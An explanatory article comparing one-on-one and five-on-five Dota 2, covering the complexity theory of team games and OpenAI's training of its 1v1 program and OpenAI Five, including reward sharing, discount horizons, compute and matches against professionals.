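It also matters who commits first. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem guarantees that neither player suffers from revealing its probabilities first if it has chosen them well. This guarantee does not hold for a team without a shared coin. If the opponent reveals its probabilities first, both teammates can write the number it uses less often and win at least half the time, but if the team reveals its own first, it can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time, so the game lacks the single value that a 1v1 game has.

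### Finding an equilibrium

A second teammate also makes good strategies harder to compute. If one person made both teammates' choices in the number game, that person would have four joint actions, with probabilities $w_{00}$, $w_{01}$, $w_{10}$ and $w_{11}$, and would guarantee $\min\{w_{11}, w_{00}\}$. Each quantity in the minimum is a single probability, so the problem is linear. Its surface has no false peaks, and linear programming, a standard method, finds the maximum, here 1/2, in polynomial time.

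The guarantee for two independent teammates is made of products such as $pq$. If both use the same probability $t$, no greater than 1/2, the guarantee is $t^2$. It rises from zero at $t = 0$ to 1/4 at $t = 1/2$, but at the midpoint, $t = 1/4$, it is only 1/16, below the 1/8 average of the two ends. Mathematicians call a problem like this nonconvex. The guarantee is also almost flat near $t = 0$. A teammate who starts writing 1 gains nothing while the other still writes 0, so a method that climbs the slope gets no direction from it. This shape comes from multiplying one teammate's probabilities by the other's, so it can't appear with only one player.

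*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) completed the classification of how this affects the complexity of finding Nash equilibria. The error in the table is the most that any player could still gain by changing only their own strategy.

| Sides | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | In P | None |
| A team of two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small |
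| A team of two or more against another such team | PPAD-complete | Shrinks as a power of the game's size |

The middle row builds on *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023). When the team's strategies are fixed, finding a lone opponent's best reply is still a linear problem. The paper's algorithm therefore adjusts the team's strategies step by step to reduce the team's worst-case loss. When small adjustments stop helping, linear programming finds a strategy for the opponent that completes an approximate equilibrium. A smoothed version of the team's worst-case loss measures progress, which places the problem in CLS.

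If the opposing side also has two members, finding their best joint reply is itself a nonconvex problem, and this argument no longer works. The 2026 proof shows how hard the problem can be by building a logic circuit out of the players' payoffs. One component rewards an opponent for finding any difference between two teammates' strategies, which forces those strategies to be nearly identical. Other components act as logic gates. Finding an equilibrium then amounts to solving a circuit problem already known to be PPAD-complete.

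The difference between the last two rows matters in practice. For a team against one opponent, the 2023 paper gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the game's size and the accuracy wanted, at least for payoffs of moderate size. Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that no such algorithm exists for 2v2 unless P equals PPAD. They say this helps explain why other researchers had seen some natural learning methods fail to converge even in 2v2 games. Training teams by self-play could run into the same problem.

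By this measure a 5v5 game is no harder than a 2v2 game, since both are complete for the same class. Two single players whose interests are not strictly opposed also have a PPAD-complete problem. The hardness result requires the error to shrink as the game grows. The difficulty for a constant number of players is still an open question when the error is fixed at, for example, 1% of the payoff, which would be accurate enough for a Dota 2 team.

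A team can also find an equilibrium and still play badly, as the worthless equilibrium in the number game shows. To get the best result it can guarantee, a team has to find the team-maxmin equilibrium, which is NP-hard even against one opponent, according to results cited in the 2023 paper by Anagnostides and colleagues.

### Teammates who see different things

In the number game, the teammates lack only a shared coin. Teammates can also have different information, and *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) showed that this makes planning much harder, even without an opponent.

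Their model is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It has the following parts:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the start;
- for each of $m$ agents, a set of actions and a set of possible observations;
- the probability $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^m)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take a given joint action;
- the probability of each combination of observations after each step;
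- one reward $R(s, a^1, \dots, a^m)$ that all the agents share.

Each agent's policy can use only that agent's past observations. The problem is to decide whether some set of policies gives an expected total reward of at least $K$ over $T$ steps, where $T$ is smaller than the number of states.

The planning problem for one agent is P-complete if the agent sees the whole state and PSPACE-complete if it sees only part of it. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two such agents with partial views. Since NEXP is provably different from P, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the two-agent problem. They add that any exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, roughly $2^{2^n}$ steps.

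The proof uses a puzzle about tiles. The input is a few types of square tile, a list of which types may sit side by side, a list of which may sit one above the other, and a number $n$. The task is to decide whether the tiles can cover an $n$-by-$n$ grid, starting with a particular tile in the upper left corner. Because $n$ is written in binary, 21 digits are enough to describe a grid of more than a trillion squares. Checking a proposed tiling takes time proportional to the number of squares, which is exponential in the length of the input, and the puzzle is NEXP-complete.

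Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a kind of interrogation:

1. The environment picks two squares of the grid at random and tells each agent the position of one of them.
2. Each agent, without knowing the other's square, names a tile type for its own.
3. The environment checks the two answers. If the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same. If the first square is the upper left corner, it must have the required tile. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must be allowed next to each other.
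4. The agents receive 0 if the answers pass and −1 if they fail.

An agent's policy assigns a tile to every position it might receive, so it is a complete tiling of the grid. The test on identical squares forces the two agents to use the same tiling, and the other tests force that tiling to obey the rules. Every pair of squares can come up, so the agents can expect a reward of 0 only if they never fail a test, which requires a valid tiling. Any method that solves all two-agent planning problems would therefore also solve the tile puzzle.

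The planning problem cannot contain the huge grid explicitly, because the translation would then take too long. Instead, the environment picks the two positions one binary digit at a time and stores only a few facts about them, such as whether they have matched so far. To check whether one column number is exactly one more than the other, it compares their digits from right to left. Adding one turns any 1s at the end into 0s, changes the next 0 to a 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the environment only has to record which part of this pattern it has reached. For a grid about a million squares wide, picking both positions takes 80 steps.

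A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose there are two tiles, A and B. A belongs in the corner, and the only pair allowed side by side is A on the left and B on the right. Any tile may stand above any other. Nobody can fill even one row of a four-by-four grid, because no tile may stand to the right of B. A single agent that saw both squares could still pass every test by answering A and B when the squares were side by side, and A for both otherwise. Two agents that each see only their own square can't do this. An agent given the second square of a row must answer B if the other agent has the first square and A if the other has the third, but it doesn't know which square the other has. They also can't agree that one will always answer A and the other always B, because their answers must match when they are given the same square.

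Even when a team's combined observations always reveal the full state, the planning problem doesn't get easier unless the agents can share what they see. Bernstein and colleagues show this by adding a third agent that sees the entire state but has only one action, which affects nothing. The problem is still NEXP-complete because the third agent can't tell the other two what it sees.

### Team games that no algorithm can solve

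*Toward a General Complexity Theory of Motion Planning* (Demaine, Hendrickson and Lynch, 2020) compares single players, pairs of opponents and teams in one kind of game. Players steer robots through a maze of passages, and using a passage can open or close others. The game ends fairly soon if each passage wears out after a limited number of uses, but it can go on for a very long time if passages are reusable. The table gives the complexity classes for mazes whose passages are complicated enough.

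| | One player | Two opponents | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages wear out | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Passages are reusable | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |

Undecidable means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every maze, however long it runs. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, because the last column adds both teammates and hidden information. In the game between two opponents, both players see the whole maze, while in the team game each player sees only the passages their own robot can reach. The move from Go to 5v5 Dota 2 similarly adds both.

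In *Cooperating in Video Games?* (2018), Coulombe and Lynch extended the undecidable case to commercial games. They proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a team can force a win in generalised versions of the shooter *Team Fortress 2*, the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Brawl* and the battle mode of *Mario Kart*.

The starting point is an abstract game played on a machine with a fixed number of states. In each round, the opponent feeds two bits into the machine and shows each of two teammates a different one. Each teammate answers with one bit. The machine changes state according to all four bits, and some states count as a win for one side or the other. The opponent sees everything, but the teammates never learn each other's bits.

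A machine with a fixed number of states can pose a problem that no algorithm can solve, because the teammates don't know its current state. If they did, they could play by a finite list giving the best answer for each state, and a computer could try all such lists. Without that knowledge, a player's best answer may depend on every bit they have seen and on what their teammate might have seen. These histories keep growing, so no finite list is guaranteed to be enough.

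Coulombe and Lynch use a map of corridors to build this machine inside *Team Fortress 2*. The position of one blue player, the runner, represents the machine's state. Red players guard the runner's way forward through small gaps in the walls. Other blue players choose their own corridors and drive off particular guards, which opens one path for the runner and leaves the others shut. Glass and solid walls control who can see whom.

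The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the map can be as large as necessary, that the number of players can grow with it, and that teammates can't chat or look at each other's screens. Coulombe and Lynch list games like Dota among those they hoped to cover next. One foreseeable obstacle is that their corridors have to hide what one teammate sees from another, whereas the fog in Dota 2 hides enemies from a whole team or from nobody on it.

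Formally, these results make *Mario Kart* harder than Go, because no algorithm can solve *Mario Kart* in general, while an exponential-time algorithm can solve Go. They don't predict which game a program will learn to play well first.

In a later paper, the same two researchers asked how much teammates would have to tell each other before the problem became solvable. Coulombe and Lynch (2022), in *Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication*, use the same abstract game but give the teammates a channel of limited capacity:

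- If each teammate can send less than one bit a round on average, the game is still undecidable.
- If each can send one bit every round before they answer, it becomes a game of perfect information, and deciding it takes only PSPACE.
- If one teammate can send a bit every round and the other can send nothing, the problem is decidable in EXPSPACE.

The threshold is one bit because each player receives one bit of private information per round. Below it, the rules of the game can fill up the channel. In the rounds when the teammates may talk, the machine requires each of them to repeat the bit that the opponent has just shown to the other, and the team loses at once if either gets it wrong, so they must use their whole message to share that bit. The real game continues in the rounds without messages, where the teammates are as isolated as before. A slow channel may therefore not help the team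 at all in the worst case, while a slightly faster one removes the difficulty altogether.

### When five players amount to one

All the results for teams depend on teammates lacking either a shared source of randomness or each other's information. If they have both, the team counts as a single player in the theory, as Farina explains for teammates who can communicate freely and privately during play.

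If one person controlled all five heroes of a Dota 2 team, their strategy would be a rule $f(h, r)$ that takes the history of observations $h$ and a random number $r$ and returns an action for each hero. Five separate players with the same rule, observations and random number could each work out all five actions and carry out their own. The team would then behave exactly as the single controller would, without anyone sending a message during the game. The random number, which is needed only if the rule involves chance, must stay hidden from the enemy, but the players can agree on it before the match or derive it from something they all see, such as a clock.

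A 5v5 game in which both teams meet these conditions is a 1v1 game with a longer list of actions. In theory, the first row of the equilibrium table then applies. But "polynomial time" there means polynomial in the size of the game written out in full, and Dota 2 is too large to write out.

Many real teams fall between the extremes because they can plan in advance but can't talk freely during play. *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) studies such teams. Finding their best strategies is NP-hard in general, even for two teammates with no enemy. It takes only polynomial time if all members of a team know the same things about the enemy and chance events, even if they don't know what their teammates have done. The running time of the paper's algorithm increases exponentially with the amount of information about the enemy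 and chance events that some teammates have and others lack.

Dota 2 is close to the easy end of this scale because teammates share their vision. OpenAI Five was even closer because its five players were copies of one network. Coulombe and Lynch noted in 2022 that OpenAI Five didn't use the text or voice chat that professionals rely on. It had less need for chat because its players had so little private information to exchange.

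Five human players are further from the ideal. All five have access to the same information, but each watches a different part of the map and makes their own decisions, and they can't tell each other everything they notice in time. They therefore face a real coordination problem, which is part of why a good team is so hard to assemble.

A shortage of shared randomness probably does a Dota 2 team little harm. It does more harm in the number game because each player chooses once, at the same moment as the others and without seeing their choices. Dota 2 players make many choices a minute and can watch each other's heroes, so if two heroes set off toward different lanes, one can turn round a second later. The harm should be greatest in group fights, which leave little time for such corrections.

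The theorems therefore don't show that 5v5 Dota 2 is in a harder class than 1v1. The case for a large gap has to rest on other differences, such as the longer match, the bigger map and the number of line-ups to learn. The card game bridge, with only two players a side, fits the theorems' assumptions much better because partners may not show each other their cards or discuss them during play.

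## What training experiments showed about five heroes

OpenAI built working programs for both 1v1 and 5v5 Dota 2, so its training runs are the most direct evidence of how much harder the team game was to learn. They include one ten-month run, a shorter second run on the finished version of the game, and many small experiments that changed one setting at a time. No experiment changed only the number of players, so any comparison of 1v1 with 5v5 involves systems that also differed in map, match length, heroes and design.

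### The two systems side by side

| | 1v1 program (August 2017) | OpenAI Five (June 2018) | OpenAI Five (by April 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores running games | 60,000 | 128,000 | 80,000 to 172,800 |
| Graphics processors (GPUs) for learning | 256 | 256, of a newer type | 480 to 1,536 |
| Size of one observation | 3.3 kilobytes | 36.8 kilobytes | About 16,000 values |
| Decisions per second | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
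| Batch (experience used for one update) | 8.4 million observations | 1.0 million observations | 1.0 to 3.1 million steps, each covering five heroes |
| Play per day | 300 years | 180 years | 250 years on average |
| Length of training | Two weeks | 19 days | 180 days, spread over ten months |

The first 5v5 system was not much larger than the 1v1 program. It had the same number of GPUs and about twice as many processor cores, and it played fewer years of Dota a day. It played 180 years a day, or 900 if each of a team's five heroes is counted separately, as in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). It trained for 19 days, a figure from Brockman that was relayed in a discussion the writer gwern started in June 2018. At these rates, the 1v1 program played about 4,200 years of matches and the first OpenAI Five about 3,400. So beating amateurs at 5v5 took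 roughly as much play as beating the best professionals at 1v1. Reaching the top of the team game took far more play, which OpenAI put at about 45,000 years in total by April 2019.

Neither system learned everything by itself. For the 1v1 program, OpenAI wrote a few dozen lists of items to buy and picked one of them for matches. It also trained the opening creep block separately, because that happens before the opponent appears. OpenAI Five used scripts to buy items, choose which abilities to improve, select which items to keep ready for use, and steer the courier, which carries purchases to the heroes. During training, the scripts randomly substituted other items that human players often buy for the same hero. According to Berner and colleagues, this was the system's only use of data from human games. They thought the agent would eventually play better if it controlled the scripted tasks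 itself, but it was already superhuman without doing so.

Some of the scripts handled part of the teamwork. For example, human teams usually have their poorest heroes buy wards, items that let the whole team see a piece of the map, and OpenAI's script did the same. The network predicted how each hero would rank in wealth at the end of the match, and the script used this prediction to decide who should buy the shared items, so the five copies of the network did not have to coordinate these purchases.

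The team version, by contrast, learned creep blocking without the special reward that the 1v1 program had needed, The Register reported. OpenAI first noticed this unaided learning in a 2v2 model that an employee had left running while on holiday. The reward was therefore probably a shortcut in 1v1, and a longer run might have made it unnecessary.

### From an observation to an action

Berner and colleagues describe the final network in detail. About seven and a half times a second, it went through these steps for each of the five heroes:

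1. The game engine supplied the observation. Nearly all of it was the same for the whole team. The exceptions were the terrain near the hero, the hero's own last action, and a few values such as the distance to each unit. If an enemy hero had vanished into the fog, the values from the last sighting stayed in place.
2. Several layers of the network compressed the observation into a single list of numbers and added a description of the hero to be controlled.
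3. The five copies pooled a quarter of that list. For each number in this quarter, every copy received the largest of the five copies' values.
4. The result went into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of network that carries information from one step to the next. It had 4,096 units and accounted for 84% of the system's 159 million parameters.
5. The output layers gave a probability for each available action, along with an estimate of the rewards still to come. The program then drew an action at random according to the probabilities.

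The five copies had identical parameters but separate memories, and they acted differently mainly because each received a different hero description. A single network therefore had to learn to play every hero in the pool, but it could also learn from all of them, since a mistake by one hero changed the parameters that the other four used. Five separate networks would each have learned from a fifth of the experience. The published experiments don't test separate networks, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

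The first OpenAI Five had a memory of 1,024 units. The long training run began at the end of June 2018 with 2,048 units, and OpenAI doubled that to 4,096 in August without restarting the training.

### How it learned

OpenAI trained both systems with an existing method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The method depends on the network's own estimate of future rewards. If an action leads to more reward than the network expected, the action has a positive advantage, $A$, and PPO makes it more likely. If it leads to less, PPO makes it less likely. Let $w$ be the new probability of the action divided by its probability when the agent took it. With OpenAI's settings, the quantity to maximise was the average of

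$$\min\{\,wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\,\},$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further earns nothing until the program collects new experience. This keeps one lucky match from changing the policy too much.

Thousands of machines played matches and sent the results to the GPUs. The GPUs computed how each parameter should change, averaged their answers and published a new version of the network after every 32 updates. At first the machines sent data only when a match was complete, which could take two hours to simulate. By then the network had changed thousands of times, and learning from the old data was often useless or harmful. In the final system the machines sent a segment after every 34 seconds of play. Berner and colleagues found that even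 a few minutes' delay slowed learning considerably, and that using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Long matches therefore made 5v5 harder for a practical reason that had little to do with strategy.

The agent played 20% of its matches against past versions of itself to guard against what OpenAI called strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against anything except its latest version. The program chose past version $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{q_i}$, where $q_i$ is a quality score. A version's score fell whenever the current agent beat it and stayed the same when the current agent lost, so the agent kept facing old versions that could still beat it.

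Agents trained through self-play can also learn habits that work only against similar opponents. OpenAI's first agent, in March 2017, beat scripted programs but struggled against humans. It began to beat humans once OpenAI randomised the health, speed and starting level of units during training. OpenAI Five inherited these randomisations and needed another for Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that guards valuable rewards. Early agents always lost to Roshan, so they learned to avoid it and kept avoiding it even when they were strong enough to win. OpenAI randomised Roshan's health during training so that some early attacks succeeded.

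The five heroes developed a bad habit of moving down one lane together and fighting anyone they met. This worked well at first, but the team missed the gold and experience in the other two lanes. OpenAI responded by assigning each hero to certain lanes at random and penalising it for leaving them. Berner and colleagues later trained one agent with these assignments and another without them, and found little difference. The agent could apparently learn to spread out without being assigned lanes.

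### Sharing the reward

When heroes share every reward, it is hard to tell whose actions earned it. If one hero kills an enemy while a teammate wanders on the other side of the map, both receive the same reward, so the training method makes the wandering more likely too. It takes many matches for such accidents to average out. Giving each hero only its own reward makes it much easier to tell which actions earned it, but then a hero has no reason to give up gold or risk its life for the team.

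OpenAI's compromise was a setting called team spirit, written $\tau$, which ranges from 0 to 1. If $\rho_i$ is the reward that hero $i$ earned and $\bar\rho$ is the average for the five heroes, hero $i$ receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With $\tau = 0$, the hero keeps everything. With $\tau = 0.3$, it receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 0.2, and the total is 1 for any value of $\tau$.

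The formula also shows why sharing slows early learning. A hero's own reward enters $r_i$ with weight $1 - \tau + \tau/5$, and each teammate's enters with weight $\tau/5$. Suppose the four teammates' rewards vary independently, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their combined contribution to $r_i$ then has standard deviation $0.4\tau\sigma$. At $\tau = 0.3$ this is $0.12\sigma$, and the hero's own reward has weight 0.76. At $\tau = 1$ it is $0.4\sigma$, and the hero's own reward has weight 0.2. Relative to the weight on the hero's own reward, teammates therefore add more than twelve times as much noise under full sharing as at $\tau = 0.3$.

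Berner and colleagues tested several values of $\tau$ in small training runs. Completely selfish heroes ($\tau = 0$) learned fastest at the very beginning, but heroes with values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. A value of 0.5 gave the greatest speed-up at TrueSkill ratings of 150 and 175, far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. The researchers expected full sharing ($\tau = 1$) to be best late in training, since a team wins or loses together, but the experiment stopped too early to test this.

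In the long training run, OpenAI gradually raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1. In the second run, Rerun, it raised team spirit from 0.3 to only 0.8, yet the resulting agent was stronger. So the heroes could cooperate at a superhuman level even though each still received a somewhat larger reward for its own successes.

The right amount of sharing may also depend on what else the agent is learning. Rerun's agents got worse when they began using Divine Rapier, a very powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. They started improving again when OpenAI removed it. In the original run, agents had encountered the item only after team spirit reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspected that the item's sudden changes of owner made rewards too variable for the network to predict, but they did not test this.

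### Coordination without messages

Irpan had expected the heroes to need some communication, though only a feed telling each copy what the others had just done, not an invented language. When OpenAI announced that its networks had no explicit communication channel, he was at first surprised that a single number, team spirit, could be enough for teamwork.

Irpan then noticed that the observations already contained most of what such a feed would supply. Teammates are always visible to one another, and each copy of the network received their positions, health, mana (the energy that spells consume) and the time left before they could use their spells again. A teammate whose position has changed must have moved, and one that has lost mana and can no longer use a spell must have just cast it. Each copy could therefore work out its teammates' actions by comparing two observations, so Irpan concluded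 that the cooperation was not so surprising.

Each copy could also, in principle, learn to predict what its teammates would do next, because they had the same parameters and nearly the same observations. It could not know their exact moves, because each copy drew its actions at random and kept its own memory. But at 7.5 decisions a second, a wrong guess soon became visible, and the agent could react in about a quarter of a second.

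The pooling in step 3 did give the final network a limited channel. The pooled numbers came from observations that included each hero's last action, so they could have carried almost exactly the feed that Irpan had in mind. They could not directly carry a copy's memory or the action it was about to choose. Berner and colleagues thought the inputs that differed between heroes might be unnecessary, but they never trained the system without them. A better test of Irpan's explanation would hide the teammates' condition from each copy and measure how much the teamwork declines.

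Some evidence suggests that the copies arrived at compatible plans. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small additional networks to predict, from the LSTM's memory, which buildings a hero would soon help to destroy. They found signs of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the team carried them out. In the first match against OG, the networks predicted attacks on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to take them. Berner and colleagues compared the predictions for all five heroes in the same match. Before several attacks, the networks predicted that all five would take part, and they did. Before a few others, the networks predicted that one or two heroes wouldn't join, and those heroes were busy elsewhere.

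A correct prediction doesn't prove that OpenAI Five had a plan. The same technique also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and OpenAI Five didn't plan those attacks. A memory that records where everyone is and who is winning may be enough for a good guess. But the predictions did change with circumstances. In the second match, the heroes approached a tower, an enemy arrived to defend it, and the technique stopped predicting an attack.

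### Learning over long matches

Berner and colleagues express the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rewards count, as a horizon,

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $T$ is the time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. The formula comes from adding up the weights of all future steps, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and converting steps into seconds. A reward loses half its weight after about $0.69H$, because $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

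For $\gamma = 0.998$, the horizon is $0.133/0.002 \approx 67$ seconds, and for $\gamma = 0.9997$ it is about 444 seconds.

| Stage of training | Horizon | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 system, at first | 67 seconds | 46 seconds |
| June 2018 system, later | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Rerun, at first | 3 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Rerun, at the end | 6 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes |

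Berner and colleagues tested whether a longer horizon helped by taking a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continuing its training with several different horizons. One version kept the three-minute horizon to control for the effect of extra training. Each version then played against the original agent. Longer horizons produced higher win rates, up to the longest tested, which was between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. The method could therefore learn from consequences many minutes away, which many researchers had believed would require new algorithms. Irpan wrote that the long horizon was the part that surprised him most.

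The network managed this even though each training sample was only 16 steps long, or 2.1 seconds of play. Its estimate of future rewards accounts for what happens after a sample ends. Suppose a certain position often leads to the destruction of a tower a minute later. The network first learns to give a high estimate to positions just before the tower falls. It then learns to give high estimates to the slightly earlier positions that lead to those, and over many updates the high estimates spread back to the decisions that started the attack.

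Rerun learned to win even though its final horizon was only six minutes, which meant that a victory 45 minutes away was discounted to about 0.06% of its value. It could do so because winning a match usually involves a series of smaller successes that come much sooner, and OpenAI rewarded those too. The experiment therefore does not show that an agent's horizon has to extend to the end of a match.

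### Rewarding only the result

OpenAI's team drew up the list of smaller rewards at the start of the project, using its knowledge of the game. Winning was worth 5 points to each hero. Destroying a barracks, an important building inside the enemy base, was worth 6, and dying subtracted 1. Heroes earn gold and kills much faster late in a match, so OpenAI reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes played. Otherwise the agent would have concentrated on the late game and neglected the opening.

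OpenAI tried rewarding agents only for winning or losing in both forms of the game. In 1v1, the agent learned about ten times more slowly this way, and its progress stalled for a while in the middle of training. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, while the best 1v1 program reached 90. OpenAI gave this run only 16 GPUs, so it might have improved further with more.

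The 5v5 run with the same kind of reward used a horizon of one hour. It reached a rating of 155, well above a scripted program's 100, but needed far more experience than an agent with the usual rewards. The two experiments used different rating scales, so 155 at 5v5 can't be compared with 70 at 1v1. Berner and colleagues watched the matches and thought the 5v5 agent played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights toward the end.

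An agent rewarded only for winning learned to fight as a group, which is good evidence that detailed rewards aren't necessary for teamwork. All five heroes share a victory equally, so the reward gave the agent no information about which of them had contributed to it. But detailed rewards saved a great deal of training, and it isn't known whether an agent without them would have reached professional level in 5v5.

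The detailed rewards also didn't match winning perfectly. While fixing another problem, a member of OpenAI's team found that after 128 of the agent's parameters were set to zero, it won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version, but its total reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues think this is why training had missed the improvement.

### Adding heroes

Berner and colleagues measured how much a larger hero pool slows learning by training agents with different pools and testing them all on the smallest one. This favoured the agents with small pools, which had practised more with the tested heroes. Even so, an agent trained with 80 heroes needed only about 25% more time to reach the same level as an agent trained with 17.

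A pool of 80 allows

$$\binom{80}{5}\binom{75}{5} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{14}$$

line-ups, about 85 million times as many as a pool of 17. If difficulty had grown in proportion to that number, the agent could not have learned anything useful. It must have learned things about one hero and one combination that also applied to others, such as when to retreat or which tower to attack.

OpenAI had less success adding heroes to its main system. After August 2018, it spent several weeks training the system with up to 25 heroes. OpenAI reported that play with the new heroes reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. It returned to a smaller pool and suggested several possible causes for the slow progress, including a network that was too small and too little time for the new heroes to catch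 up.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. The small experiment covered only early training, when agents learn general skills that suit almost any hero. The main system already played its old heroes expertly, so it had to learn a new hero's finer points against opponents that had mastered theirs. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that the slowdown might grow later in training. OpenAI never trained a full-strength agent on 80 heroes, so we can only guess how much training the unrestricted game would require.

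### The computing bill

OpenAI Five had used $770 \pm 50$ petaflop/s-days of computation by the time it beat OG, where one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. The figure includes only the GPUs that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Choosing the heroes' actions and running the games each cost about the same amount.

The total also includes the training needed to adapt to a game that kept changing. Valve released new versions, and OpenAI kept adding items, observations and actions that it had left out at first. To avoid starting over each time, the team developed a procedure called surgery. When they added a new input to the network, for example, they connected it with a weight of zero, so the network behaved exactly as before and could gradually learn to use the new information. OpenAI performed surgery more than twenty times in ten months.

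In May 2019, after the match, OpenAI trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, with the final network design. Training took two months and $150 \pm 5$ petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original total, and Rerun won more than 98% of its matches against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun is therefore the better guide to how much time and compute restricted 5v5 takes to learn once the engineers know what they are doing, though they knew this only because of the first run.

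For the 1v1 program, one can make a rough estimate from its hardware. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of the computation behind well-known AI systems, multiplies the number of GPUs by their speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency of 33%. The 1v1 program's GPUs were K80s, which the survey rates at 0.0085 petaflop/s each. Two weeks of training then comes to

$$256 \times 0.0085 \times 14 \times 0.33 \approx 10 \text{ petaflop/s-days}.$$

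By this estimate, Rerun used about 15 times as much training compute as the 1v1 program, and the original OpenAI Five about 77 times as much. The method can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The agents also stopped training at different skill levels, with Rerun becoming much stronger than the version that had beaten the world champions. A range of 10 to 100 times as much compute seems reasonable for the team game compared with the duel, as OpenAI played them. That range includes the effects of the team game's longer matches, larger map and extra heroes.

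One other study measured both forms with the same instrument. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, asked how much experience a learning program can usefully average before each update. An average over a few observations is mostly noise, while beyond a certain point more observations hardly improve it. The turning point should lie near the gradient noise scale,

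$$B = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}.$$

Here $G$ is the true direction of improvement, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the directions estimated from single observations vary around it. Early in training, the noise scale was about 100,000 observations for both 1v1 and 5v5 Dota 2. Averaged over training, it was 300,000 for 1v1 and 24 million for 5v5, which is 80 times as large.

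McCandlish and colleagues suspected that the greater variety of situations in 5v5 explained the difference. Their 1v1 agents fought in a small part of the map with fixed abilities, while the 5v5 agents used the whole map and could meet in far more configurations. The factor of 80 is also uncertain. When the researchers measured the turning point for 1v1 directly by training with many batch sizes, they got 3 million, ten times the noise scale. They lacked the resources to do the same for 5v5, for which they had only a lower bound of about 8 million. The true ratio could therefore be as small as three.

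Using more machines can largely overcome the difficulty of a high noise scale, since they can collect the extra experience at the same time. This helps explain why OpenAI made so much progress by enlarging its system. But in an early-training experiment by Berner and colleagues, a batch eight times as large made learning only about two and a half times as fast.

Training computation doesn't show that Dota 2 is harder than Go. Berner and colleagues wrote that OpenAI Five used batches 50 to 150 times larger than those of the original 2016 AlphaGo, a model 20 times larger and 25 times as much training time. But DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published in 2017, each used more than $10^{23}$ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*. Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* lists OpenAI Five at $6.7 \times 10^{22}$, which agrees with OpenAI's own total, and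 AlphaZero at $1.1 \times 10^{20}$. The figures for programs that mastered Go thus differ about a thousandfold, and OpenAI Five falls between them. Some of that spread may come from what each estimate includes, because producing practice games can take more computation than learning from them.

OpenAI could have isolated the effect of team size by training agents for 1v1, 2v2 and 5v5 under otherwise equal conditions. The 2v2 model from the holiday shows that it had the software to do this, but OpenAI reported only that the model had learned to block creeps.

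## Matches against professional players

OpenAI tested programs for both forms of the game against professional Dota 2 players. In August 2017, the 1v1 program won 26 of 27 games against current and former professionals, excluding three games that one of them played against an older version. In August 2018, OpenAI Five played its first five games against professional teams and lost four. It won the next twelve. How well these records reflect the difficulty of the two games depends on the rules, which OpenAI kept changing, and on what the programs could see and do that people can't.

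### The 1v1 matches

OpenAI got its first results from reinforcement learning in Dota 2 on 1 March 2017, when an agent playing an archer learned to shoot a scripted opponent while keeping out of its reach. By early June the program could beat a tester near the 15th percentile of players. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional in the top 0.01%, and a month later OpenAI began testing it against professionals. The ratings below are in MMR, the score Valve uses to match players of similar strength.

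| August 2017 | Opponent | MMR | Score for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | Blitz (former professional) | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7th | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7th | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9th | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
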